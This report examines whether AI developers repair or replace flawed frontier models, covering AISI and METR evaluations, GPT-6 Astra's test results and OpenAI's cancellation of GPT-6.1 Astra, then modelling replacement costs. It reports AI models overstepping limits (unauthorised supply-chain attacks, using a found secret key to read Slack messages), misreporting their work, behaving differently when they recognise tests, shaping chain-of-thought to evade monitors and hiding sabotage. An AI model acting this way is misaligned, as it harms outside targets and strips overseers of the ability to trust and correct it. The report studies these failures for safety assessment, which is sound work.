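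AISI's researchers later rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and ran more experiments. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

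A developer who had checked the repair by asking the model questions would have been satisfied with the answers. Anthropic's training had evidently taught the model to recognise the harm, but recognising it did not reliably stop the model in the middle of a task. The billing agent's developer should therefore count false reports in real jobs, and give little weight to whether the agent can explain why false reports are wrong.

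### Models that recognise a test

Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning that the people it targeted were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that its reasons for thinking so were invalid. This is an unusual example of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers mostly worry about a model that behaves well because it has spotted the test and might behave worse in ordinary use.

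Test results are hard to interpret when a model may have recognised the test, because a developer can argue that it misbehaved only because it knew nobody would get hurt, and a critic can argue that it behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that the setting is simulated. That seems right, since Mythos 5 reasoned that a setting was simulated when the people involved were real.

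The problem is getting worse in at least one company's models. Anthropic examines the internal activity of its models during automated audits, and has another model score how far awareness of the test influenced what they did. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that the awareness is linked to an actual choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects the figures:

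| Model | Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The post objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how detecting a test changes a model's behaviour. The model might behave better, worse or much the same, and the percentages don't show which.

A rough calculation shows why the missing estimate matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of audits, and awareness of the test influences its choice in 43% of them and prevents all misbehaviour in those. All the misbehaviour then occurs in the other 57%, where the rate is 1%/0.57, or about 1.8%. A developer could tolerate an error of that size, but the calculation assumes the model is equally likely to notice every test. If it mainly notices the most tempting ones, which are often the most contrived,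 the true rate in tempting situations could be far higher. If the audits find no misbehaviour, the calculation gives zero regardless of what the model would do unobserved.

Anthropic's result of zero for blackmail has this weakness, because newer models may have read about the test. A fix can also unintentionally make the problem worse. Developers often train models on scenarios resembling their tests, which could teach a model to recognise tests as well as how to behave in them.

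Outside testers have differed on how serious a problem it is that models can recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one tester declined to give an opinion on whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model so often mentioned being in a test. By contrast, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did not often express a firm belief that it was in a safety evaluation. This is only partly reassuring, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers can look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that the format of the prompt can distort the results.

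Since the Mythos 5 incident, newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5 in similar exercises. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The two organisations have far more access to these models than anyone else, and they still can't settle whether the fault has gone.

Replacing the model would not remove this uncertainty. A developer that retrained from scratch would have to test the new model too, and a capable model with a different design might also recognise a test. The developer could avoid the problem only with the kind of safety argument Russell wants, which doesn't rest on tests.

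### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

The hardest thing for a developer to show is that all its training and testing, taken together, have left no dangerous fault in a model. Anthropic tried to show this in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). It argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to cause harm covertly, and that the faults it knows about would do little damage. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed fault that affects its behaviour everywhere. A fault that appears only in certain situations is harder to rule out, so Anthropic also relies on monitoring and other safeguards to limit the harm.

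The report lists weaknesses in its argument. Anthropic's models might recognise tests more often than it believes. Faults that depend on the situation might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. Relevant abilities and tendencies could also change suddenly as models get larger.

METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of frontier models, had already raised the first of these concerns in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It disagreed with Anthropic mainly over whether evaluation awareness had weakened the alignment tests. METR returned to the subject in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the August report.

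Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to conclude that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

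Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, although it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

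The evidence Anthropic presented is consistent with either a hidden fault or no fault, which was the reviewers' main complaint. The review therefore does not show that Anthropic's repairs have failed. But the reviewers expected little harm because models aren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and that is a poor basis for relying on repair in the long run. If models are safe mainly for this reason, they become less safe as they become more capable, unless the evidence about their behaviour improves too.

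That could happen soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examined the danger that AI could speed up AI research beyond people's control. This time METR had extensive access to unpublished Anthropic data. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

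In every measured repair, researchers knew exactly what fault or knowledge they were trying to remove, and tested whether further training would bring it back.

| Fault or unwanted knowledge | Fix | Measured reduction | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following planted hints (GPT-OSS-20B, He and colleagues) | Supervised fine-tuning | From 70.3% to 5.9% | 11.1% after unrelated training; 35.5% after 2,000 examples of cheating |
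| The same | PEARL | From 70.3% to 2.0% | 4.1% after unrelated training; 21.8% after 2,000 examples of cheating |
| Harmful answers after training on insecure code (GPT-OSS-20B, He and colleagues) | Supervised fine-tuning on general safety examples | From 29.5% to 3.83% | 14.82% after 18,000 more examples of insecure code |
| The same | PEARL | From 29.5% to 1.02% | Under 2% after the same 18,000 examples |
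| Facts learned in pretraining (mainly Llama 3 8B, Deeb and Roger) | Three unlearning methods | Large drop in accuracy with two methods, smaller with the third | Retraining on other facts recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy |
| Invented birthdays learned in fine-tuning (Deeb and Roger) | The same three methods | The model appeared to forget them | Under 35% recovered with two methods; a high share with RMU |

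## What happened when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI assessed GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, shortly before its planned release and decided to cancel it. Unlike the Anthropic models that METR reviewed, it was not yet in use. The decision is the most direct recent test of whether a frontier developer will give up a model for safety's sake.

### GPT-6 Astra's better test results

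OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The evidence for "aligned" is in the system card, which mostly compares Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked its action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
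| Attacked a system planted outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions it found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Drew a flag for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so it can't have trained the model on them. Another result is directly relevant to the billing agent. When a task needed a search tool that was missing, Sol failed to report the problem ten times as often as Astra.

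Most of these tests deliberately provoke misbehaviour, but the last row is closer to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI agents and had both models redo the final step. A monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Nothing in the conversation indicated that anyone had allowed this. Although Astra drew fewer flags overall, it drew more than Sol for searching for credentials.

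These are large gains, and OpenAI credits them to changes in training of the kind that supporters of repair recommend.

Astra's safety gains over Sol may be smaller than they look, because Astra recognises tests more often. Its reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model mentioned being evaluated, Astra's advantage grew slightly, from 53% to about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which is somewhat reassuring. But Apollo Research, the outside evaluator that ran the data-falsification test, found mentions of being evaluated in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. On September 9, OpenAI revised the system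 card to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

### A model that is harder to monitor

GPT-6 Astra behaved better than Sol in these tests but is also harder to monitor. Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers check this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour, mostly using other AI models. Astra writes less of it and leaves out more of the reasoning that would reveal misbehaviour.

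Astra can also shape its reasoning on request, which is worrying because a model with that ability could hide things. OpenAI asked its models questions and told them how to think, for example by avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI told the models to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

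When OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage and hide it, the model sometimes got past monitors that had access only to its reasoning. Monitors that also had access to its actions did much better, and a specialised monitor with access to everything caught nearly all the successful sabotage. OpenAI's regular monitoring system sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority level, which pages the security team.

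OpenAI doesn't know why control over reasoning has increased so much. It is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture are not responsible, and it saw the ability grow during reinforcement learning. If that is right, the problem arose in post-training, and a developer might be able to reverse it without a new base model. OpenAI is trying to find out whether it can do this in future runs. It has also said it will not accept further losses beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

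### Attacks in AISI's simulations

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and got a much less favorable result. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, to see whether it would launch supply-chain attacks on outside targets. These attacks tamper with software that the victim depends on. AISI simulated everything and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks.

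The system card, published at launch, reports supply-chain attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. At the end of September, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported a rate of 29.2% from AISI's full study.

| Condition | Earlier version of the test | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Usual instructions, all scenarios | 60 of 499 (12%) | 29.2% |
| Usual instructions, ten worst scenarios | | 26 of 50 (52%) |
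| Instructions that spelled out the limits | 2 of 500 (0.4%) | 4 of 49 (8%), in the ten worst scenarios |

The rates differ because AISI changed the test. The full study, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), explains that the model often noticed that its surroundings were simulated in the earlier version, so the researchers made them more realistic. The rise from 12% to 29.2% therefore doesn't show that Astra got worse during September. The rise in the bottom row, from 0.4% to 8%, also means little, because the later figure comes only from scenarios where the model had behaved worst.

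Astra's attack rate went up in a more realistic test. AISI had also improved its ways of analysing the model's reasoning, so realism may not account for the increase. But the result gives little support to the idea that Astra attacked only because it could tell that nobody real was involved. In that case, attacks should have become less frequent as the test became more realistic.

Souly and colleagues think awareness of the simulation may have contributed to some of the attacks. They still find the behaviour concerning, partly because the model would describe a target as real at one point and simulated at another, and sometimes attacked anyway. Its reasons for suspecting a simulation were not always good. It once declared a 64-character string fake because it had miscounted the length as 63.

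AISI's ranking of the models is the reverse of OpenAI's. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra attempted the most serious form of attack in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, although AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. In OpenAI's own hacking test, Sol attacked a forbidden target more than half the time and Astra never did. Both tests used hard exercises with the production safeguards off and offered a shortcut outside the assigned task.

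One possible explanation is that OpenAI's training fixed only part of the fault. It penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks, which may have taught the model not to tamper with the test's own machinery without teaching it to leave strangers' software alone. Another is that Sol was less able or less persistent at this kind of attack. The two tests differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right, but a developer that had run only one of them would have wrongly predicted the result of the other.

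Astra's requests for permission also suggest that the repair was incomplete. Asking first is a good habit, but it doesn't protect anyone if the model treats any reply as approval. In the ten worst scenarios, Astra asked the operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs, while the two older models never asked. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement and carry on. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was automated.

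Patching the instructions with one sentence, which said that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, cut the rate of the most serious attacks in those scenarios from 52% to 8%. That rate is still far too high for an agent with a real internet connection.

OpenAI knew about the problem when it released GPT-6 Astra, since the launch system card includes AISI's earlier figures. It relied partly on the safeguards that AISI had switched off. Souly and colleagues think these would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all outside use of the model with tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

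### OpenAI's pauses in training

By then OpenAI had begun interrupting its own work for safety reasons. During hacking exercises over the summer, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by tightening its controls on training and testing. It paused noncompliant internal work on Astra-class models until that work met the new rules, and it required these models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely.

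*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) also points to two decisions to pause model development over safety concerns. One came to light around a *Time* interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on August 26. The *Guardian* reported the other on September 27, as accounts of misbehaving agents increased. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) lists several incidents. OpenAI admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, and had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users.

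Pauses like these show that a frontier developer can stop for a while under pressure. They are weaker evidence that it can replace a model, because a developer that pauses a training run loses only time. It keeps the saved weights and can resume training from them.

### The cancellation

On Monday, September 28, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI confirmed the report the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the public account of what went wrong.

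Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting truthfully what it had done. Gangwar adds that the model tried to hide what it had or hadn't done and used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task without asking anyone.

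Each of these faults makes the other more dangerous. A person can often undo an unauthorised action if the agent admits to it, and a false report about harmless work does limited damage. But if an agent oversteps and then covers it up, its user has no reason to check what it did.

They are also the two areas in which OpenAI had just reported its biggest improvements. GPT-6 Astra was much better than Sol at respecting limits and admitting failure, but the next version, due weeks later, was worse than GPT-6 Astra at both. OpenAI's experience suggests that such gains can be lost in a single update, even at a company that is measuring them closely. That counts against the claim, made by supporters of repair, that developers can make each new model safer than the last. But outsiders cannot tell from "worse than its predecessor" how much worse the new version was, so the decline may have been small.

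Jain described a trade-off that could explain the fault. She said OpenAI wants to keep a model within its task while "also avoiding laziness" when the task becomes difficult. Training that rewards an agent for persisting will sometimes reward it for getting past an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. Gangwar reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to improve on GPT-6 Astra especially in working without human help. Persistence is useful in that kind of work, but overstepping is also hardest to catch there. If this trade-off does explain the fault, OpenAI could not train it away without giving up some of the model's main selling point.

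The cancellation came at an awkward time, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company could have announced the model. Instead, Jackson noted, some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. He expected sceptics to dismiss the cancellation as a way of advertising how powerful the model was, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. The sceptics' explanation is possible, but a publicity stunt of this kind would have risked losing customers and alarming investors.

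AISI published its full study, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), on the same Monday. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and continued to sell it. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra kept users from getting a model that OpenAI considered worse, but they could still use one that had attacked outsiders in 29% of AISI's runs when its safeguards were off. OpenAI seems to have judged GPT-6.1 Astra at least partly by comparing it with the previous model. That standard prevents backsliding, but it does little to establish whether the previous model was safe enough.

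### What OpenAI kept

Jackson reports that OpenAI cancelled the release but said it would use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model to create future versions of GPT-6, while it worked on the failings that had stopped the release. Davis's summary mentions only further research, which a company can do on a model it never means to sell. Jackson describes a plan to sell models built on the same base model, which amounts to repair rather than retraining from scratch.

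Whether the plan was sensible depends on where the deception came from. The persistence that Jain described comes from reinforcement learning, and the control over reasoning that OpenAI saw growing in GPT-6 Astra seems to as well. If the worst faults came from that stage, discarding the base model would have wasted a great deal of useful work. OpenAI's engineers are best placed to judge because they have the training records, but they also have the strongest reasons to hope that the base model, the expensive part, is sound.

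Critics of the current approach would say the trouble begins in the base model. Advocates of retraining would want to know what its pretraining data contained about AI systems that deceive people. Bengio, who blames the whole method of training, would say OpenAI had discovered one of its many bad results. The public facts about GPT-6.1 Astra can't settle this. OpenAI would have to run the same post-training on a different base model and see whether the deception came back.

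### GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Astra

After cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI reused the version number for GPT-6.1 Terra, which it released in October. It had already used the name Terra for one of its GPT-5.6 models. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's page of safety documents, lists Terra's safety report as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card. This suggests that OpenAI considered Terra similar enough to GPT-6 Astra to need only a supplement, though OpenAI does not name Terra's base model there.

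GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI's system card reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra more often failed to mention obstacles it knew about, a milder form of the dishonesty that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1. It was also easier to jailbreak, or get past its safety training with cleverly written prompts, and OpenAI responded by adjusting what the model refuses to do. It showed more awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra, which makes its good results harder to trust.

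Outsiders have found some encouraging signs. Gray Swan, for example, measured a cheating rate of 0.8%, the lowest in its comparison. But GPT-6.2 Astra is also very capable at hacking. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards off, both models solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which has no deliberately planted way in. The test measured ability, not willingness, but it means that even a low rate of unauthorised attacks could do serious damage.

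GPT-6.2 Astra would be excellent evidence about repair if OpenAI built it on GPT-6.1's base model. This is plausible because the plan Jackson reported covers future versions of GPT-6, which would include GPT-6.2. However, the plan dates from September and doesn't confirm what OpenAI did in November.

If GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra share a base model, OpenAI took a base that had produced an unacceptably deceptive model and, in seven weeks, used it to produce one that did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests. Most of the fault would then have come from later training, though some of it may have survived, since GPT-6.2 Astra still left out obstacles. If OpenAI used a different base model, we can learn almost nothing from GPT-6.2 Astra's results about whether GPT-6.1 Astra's base could be repaired.

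### Forgoing a release and returning to repair

Someone who trusts OpenAI can say that it did what critics had long claimed no company in a race would do. It had a model ready to sell within weeks and a conference at which to announce it. Its own tests found that the model was more deceptive than the last, and it gave up the release, apparently without an order from any government. (Jackson, who praises the decision, still objects that a private company was the one making it.)

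A critic could accept all of that and still argue that the cancellation was part of the usual cycle of repair. By mid-November OpenAI was selling a more capable Astra from the same family, with some new weaknesses and another round of adjustments to cover them.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release at a frontier company, but poor evidence that the company would abandon a base model, let alone a design. The first point was far from obvious beforehand. The second wasn't tested, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime and its plan let it reuse GPT-6.1's pretraining. A developer that traced the deception to the base model would have to discard that pretraining and pay to redo it.

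## What it costs to replace a frontier model

If OpenAI had thrown away GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, the most obvious loss would have been the pretraining run, but it probably wouldn't have been the largest. A developer that is thinking about replacing a model should keep five costs apart:

- the money it has already spent on training the old model
- a new training run of the same design
- research to make a new design competitive
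- rebuilding the chips, software and skills that suit the old design
- revenue lost to delay

A developer that only wants safer training data has to pay for a new training run and perhaps accept some delay. If it wants a different design, it also has to pay for research and rebuilding.

### Money already spent

Money spent on a finished training run is a sunk cost, because no later decision can recover it. If a developer spent $500 million on a model, it is $500 million poorer whether it keeps the model or deletes it, so the sum shouldn't affect the choice.

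The model itself can still earn money or serve as the starting point for the next one, so OpenAI wasn't necessarily making a mistake about sunk costs when it kept GPT-6.1's base model.

Past spending still influences decisions, partly through budgets and investors. A research team that has used its share of the year's chips on one run has to take the chips for a second run from another project. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, explains that the largest developers' building plans cost far more than their current profits. They need outside money, and an expensive model that never reaches customers may make investors doubt the next request. A developer is right to count that future cost, though it may not be large at the moment, since Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

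Protecting reputations is harder to defend as a reason to keep a model. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to divide research money between a company's divisions. They gave more to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves earlier. An executive who approved a training run has a similar reason to believe that one more round of post-training will fix the model. That executive may also be the one who decides whether to replace it, even though their embarrassment would cost the company nothing.

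### A new run of the same design

Training runs are expensive, but they are a small part of what frontier developers now spend. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million and that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less.

More recent models did not necessarily cost more to train. Kaplan (2026), who is Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. The total includes post-training, according to a clarification from Anthropic that backslashN (2026) relayed on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. Another user replied that the largest models, such as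 Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because the claim covers only "most" models.

Kaplan's figure can be turned into dollars with a formula from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

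Denain and Wu assume that a chip has a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of that speed, and that an hour on the chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. Under these assumptions, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs between about $120 million and $560 million. This is only a rough guide to Anthropic's costs, because Denain and Wu chose these values for Chinese developers. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently, which raises the cost, while newer chips lower it.

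Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about as much as the company normally spends in one to five days, though the run would take weeks or months.

The cost of training a model to a given level of ability is also falling quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach the same ability by a factor of about six each year. By that estimate, a developer could match a $500 million training run for about $83 million a year later. This helps a developer that wants to rebuild last year's model with safer data, but it doesn't help much if customers expect this year's level of ability.

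A new base model also needs new post-training, which has become more expensive. Epoch AI reports that until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training. They then found ways to get much more out of reinforcement learning and began to scale it up, so post-training is no longer nearly free compared with pretraining.

### Research to make a new design competitive

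Before a developer trains a model for release, it runs many smaller experiments to find out what works. It also generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to be sure it has the right method before it commits to a long training run.

Denain and Wu compared this spending with the cost of the final runs at three companies.

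| Company | Research and development computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion working out what to train and $500 million on the training itself. The estimates have wide margins of error, and one video model accounts for much of MiniMax's higher share, but the general pattern seems to have lasted. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and used less than a third of it to serve customers.

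A developer that retrains the same design can reuse nearly all of this research. It knows how large to make the network and how fast to adjust the weights, and it can predict the result. Kaplan notes that researchers can use a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, to forecast how strong it will be after pretraining. With a new network, the developer would have to work out these forecasts again, and with a different training objective it might have no comparable measure. Many of its tests, graders and datasets would still be usable in either case.

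How far behind would a new design start? Suppose it needs $k$ times as much computing power as the current design to reach the same ability. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the new design is behind by

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln 6} \text{ years}$$

A design that needs twice the computing power is about five months behind, and one that needs ten times as much is about 15 months behind. Removable weights add 5% or 6%, which is a lag of less than two weeks. A developer could close a small gap by spending more, since doubling a $500 million training run costs another $500 million. But if the finished model also needs more computing power for every answer, the developer pays that extra cost for as long as it has customers.

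Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can skip many experiments by learning from published papers, rumours and other companies' models. The evidence for this is thin, since MiniMax's spending fits the idea and Z.ai's doesn't. Nobody has yet built a frontier model of a radically safer design, so the first company to try would have nobody to copy. It would pay for the failed experiments, and its rivals could then adopt whatever worked. Each company would rather go second, which is a good argument for funding the early research with public or charitable money.

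### Chips, software and skills

Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth about $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the documents the company filed before selling shares to the public. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a lower total and adds that the company plans its own data centres.

Not all of this is a cost of replacement, because the developer can train the new model on the same chips if it does the same kind of arithmetic as the old one. A transformer trained for a different objective, which is roughly what Bengio wants, would run on them just as well, but a system that relied mainly on logical search would run badly, and the developer would have to buy other hardware.

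A developer whose chips don't suit the replacement model could still recover some of their cost by renting them out. SpaceX rents out some of its data centre capacity, and its customers include Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

Software is more specialised. Engineers write code that spreads one network over thousands of chips and answers millions of requests at once, and they tune it to the details of that network. Researchers also spend years learning which warning signs matter in a training run. Nobody publishes the cost of replacing this code and knowledge. It is probably small for retraining, where nearly everything carries over, but could run to billions of dollars for a very different network.

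### Revenue lost to delay

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. That is about $8 billion a month, which would pay for a Grok 4 training run every two days.

A developer that delays a model keeps some of this revenue, because customers can go on using an older one. It loses revenue from customers who leave for something better and from potential customers who never sign up. OpenAI seems to have taken this risk seriously in 2025. Epoch AI argues that the company could have built GPT-5 on a larger base model, but that doing so would have taken too much time or too many experiments while Anthropic was ahead in coding. OpenAI used a smaller base model instead and released GPT-5 in August.

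Anthropic's revenue gives some idea of the sums involved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. Mowshowitz calls the third quarter disappointing because revenue grew by "only" 45% in three months. He attributes this partly to Claude models being unpopular while GPT-6 Astra was impressing people.

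These figures imply that revenue had grown by nearly 150% in the previous quarter. At that pace, Anthropic would have taken in about $12 billion more between July and September than it did. The loss was at most that large, since such growth was bound to slow and Mowshowitz mentions other causes, including a possible summer lull. But even $3 billion would pay for several training runs, and Anthropic hadn't withdrawn anything.

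### When replacement is worth the cost

Let $K$ be the cost of the old training run. Let $p_0$ be the chance that the old model causes a disaster, after the best available repairs, and let $p_1$ be the same chance for its replacement. The disaster would do damage worth $D$. Then keeping the old model has an expected cost of

$$K + p_0 D$$

and replacing it has an expected cost of

$$K + p_1 D + T + R + S + L$$

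where $T$ is the new training run, $R$ is the redesign research, $S$ is the cost of switching chips, software and skills, and $L$ is the loss from delay. $K$ appears in both, so it cancels out, and replacement is the better choice when

$$(p_0 - p_1)\,D > T + R + S + L$$

Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a month and finds a serious fault in its best model. It withdraws the model and moves customers back to an older, safer one until the replacement is ready. The numbers below are invented, although the training and research costs are close to the real ones above.

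| Cost | Retraining the same design | Building a new design |
|---|---|---|
| New training ($T$) | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Research ($R$) | $0.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Chips, software and skills ($S$) | $0.1 billion | $3 billion |
| Delay ($L$) | $4 billion (20% of revenue for 4 months) | $45 billion (50% of revenue for 18 months) |
| Total | $5.1 billion | $59 billion |

Delay makes up more than three quarters of the total in both columns. The training run, which people usually have in mind when they say replacement costs too much, is a tenth of the total in one column and less than a fiftieth in the other.

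Suppose the repaired model has a 2% chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster over three years of use. Retraining would reduce the chance to 0.5%, and a new design would reduce it to 0.1%. Retraining would be worth its cost, since it would prevent an expected $15 billion of harm for $5.1 billion. The new design would prevent an expected $19 billion of harm but cost $59 billion, so it would be worthwhile only if the disaster did more than about $3.1 trillion of damage.

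Bengio and others worry about disasters far worse than that. If $D$ were $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, a new design would be worth $59 billion even if it lowered the chance of disaster by only one in 1,700. Most of the disagreement between the camps is therefore about the probabilities, which can't be determined by accounting. Supporters of repair think $p_0$ is already low, while their critics think it is high. $p_1$ might even be larger than $p_0$, at least at first, because a new design's faults would be unfamiliar.

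The developer can avoid most of the cost of delay by continuing to sell the faulty model while it builds the replacement, but the public bears the risk in the meantime. If the danger is spread evenly over the three years, about a ninth of the benefit is lost during the four months of retraining. Retraining then prevents $13.3 billion of expected harm at a cost of $1.1 billion. The new design takes 18 months, so half its benefit is lost. It prevents $9.5 billion of expected harm at a cost of $14 billion, and its largest cost is now research instead of delay.

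Given these numbers, a developer should put safer data into its next base model and keep selling the current one, unless the fault is too serious to tolerate for four months.

### When outsiders bear the harm

So far the example has counted all the damage, no matter who suffers it. A company that looks only at its own accounts will count much less. If it bears a share $s$ of the harm, it will replace the model when

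$$s\,(p_0 - p_1)\,D > T + R + S + L$$

Suppose the company bears 10% of the harm ($s$ = 10%), and victims, insurers and governments bear the rest. Withdrawing the model and retraining would save the company an expected $1.5 billion but cost it $5.1 billion, so it refuses, even though the world would be almost $10 billion better off. It would have to bear about a third of the harm before it agreed. If it can keep selling the old model while it retrains, it saves an expected $1.33 billion at a cost of $1.1 billion, so retraining is narrowly worthwhile.

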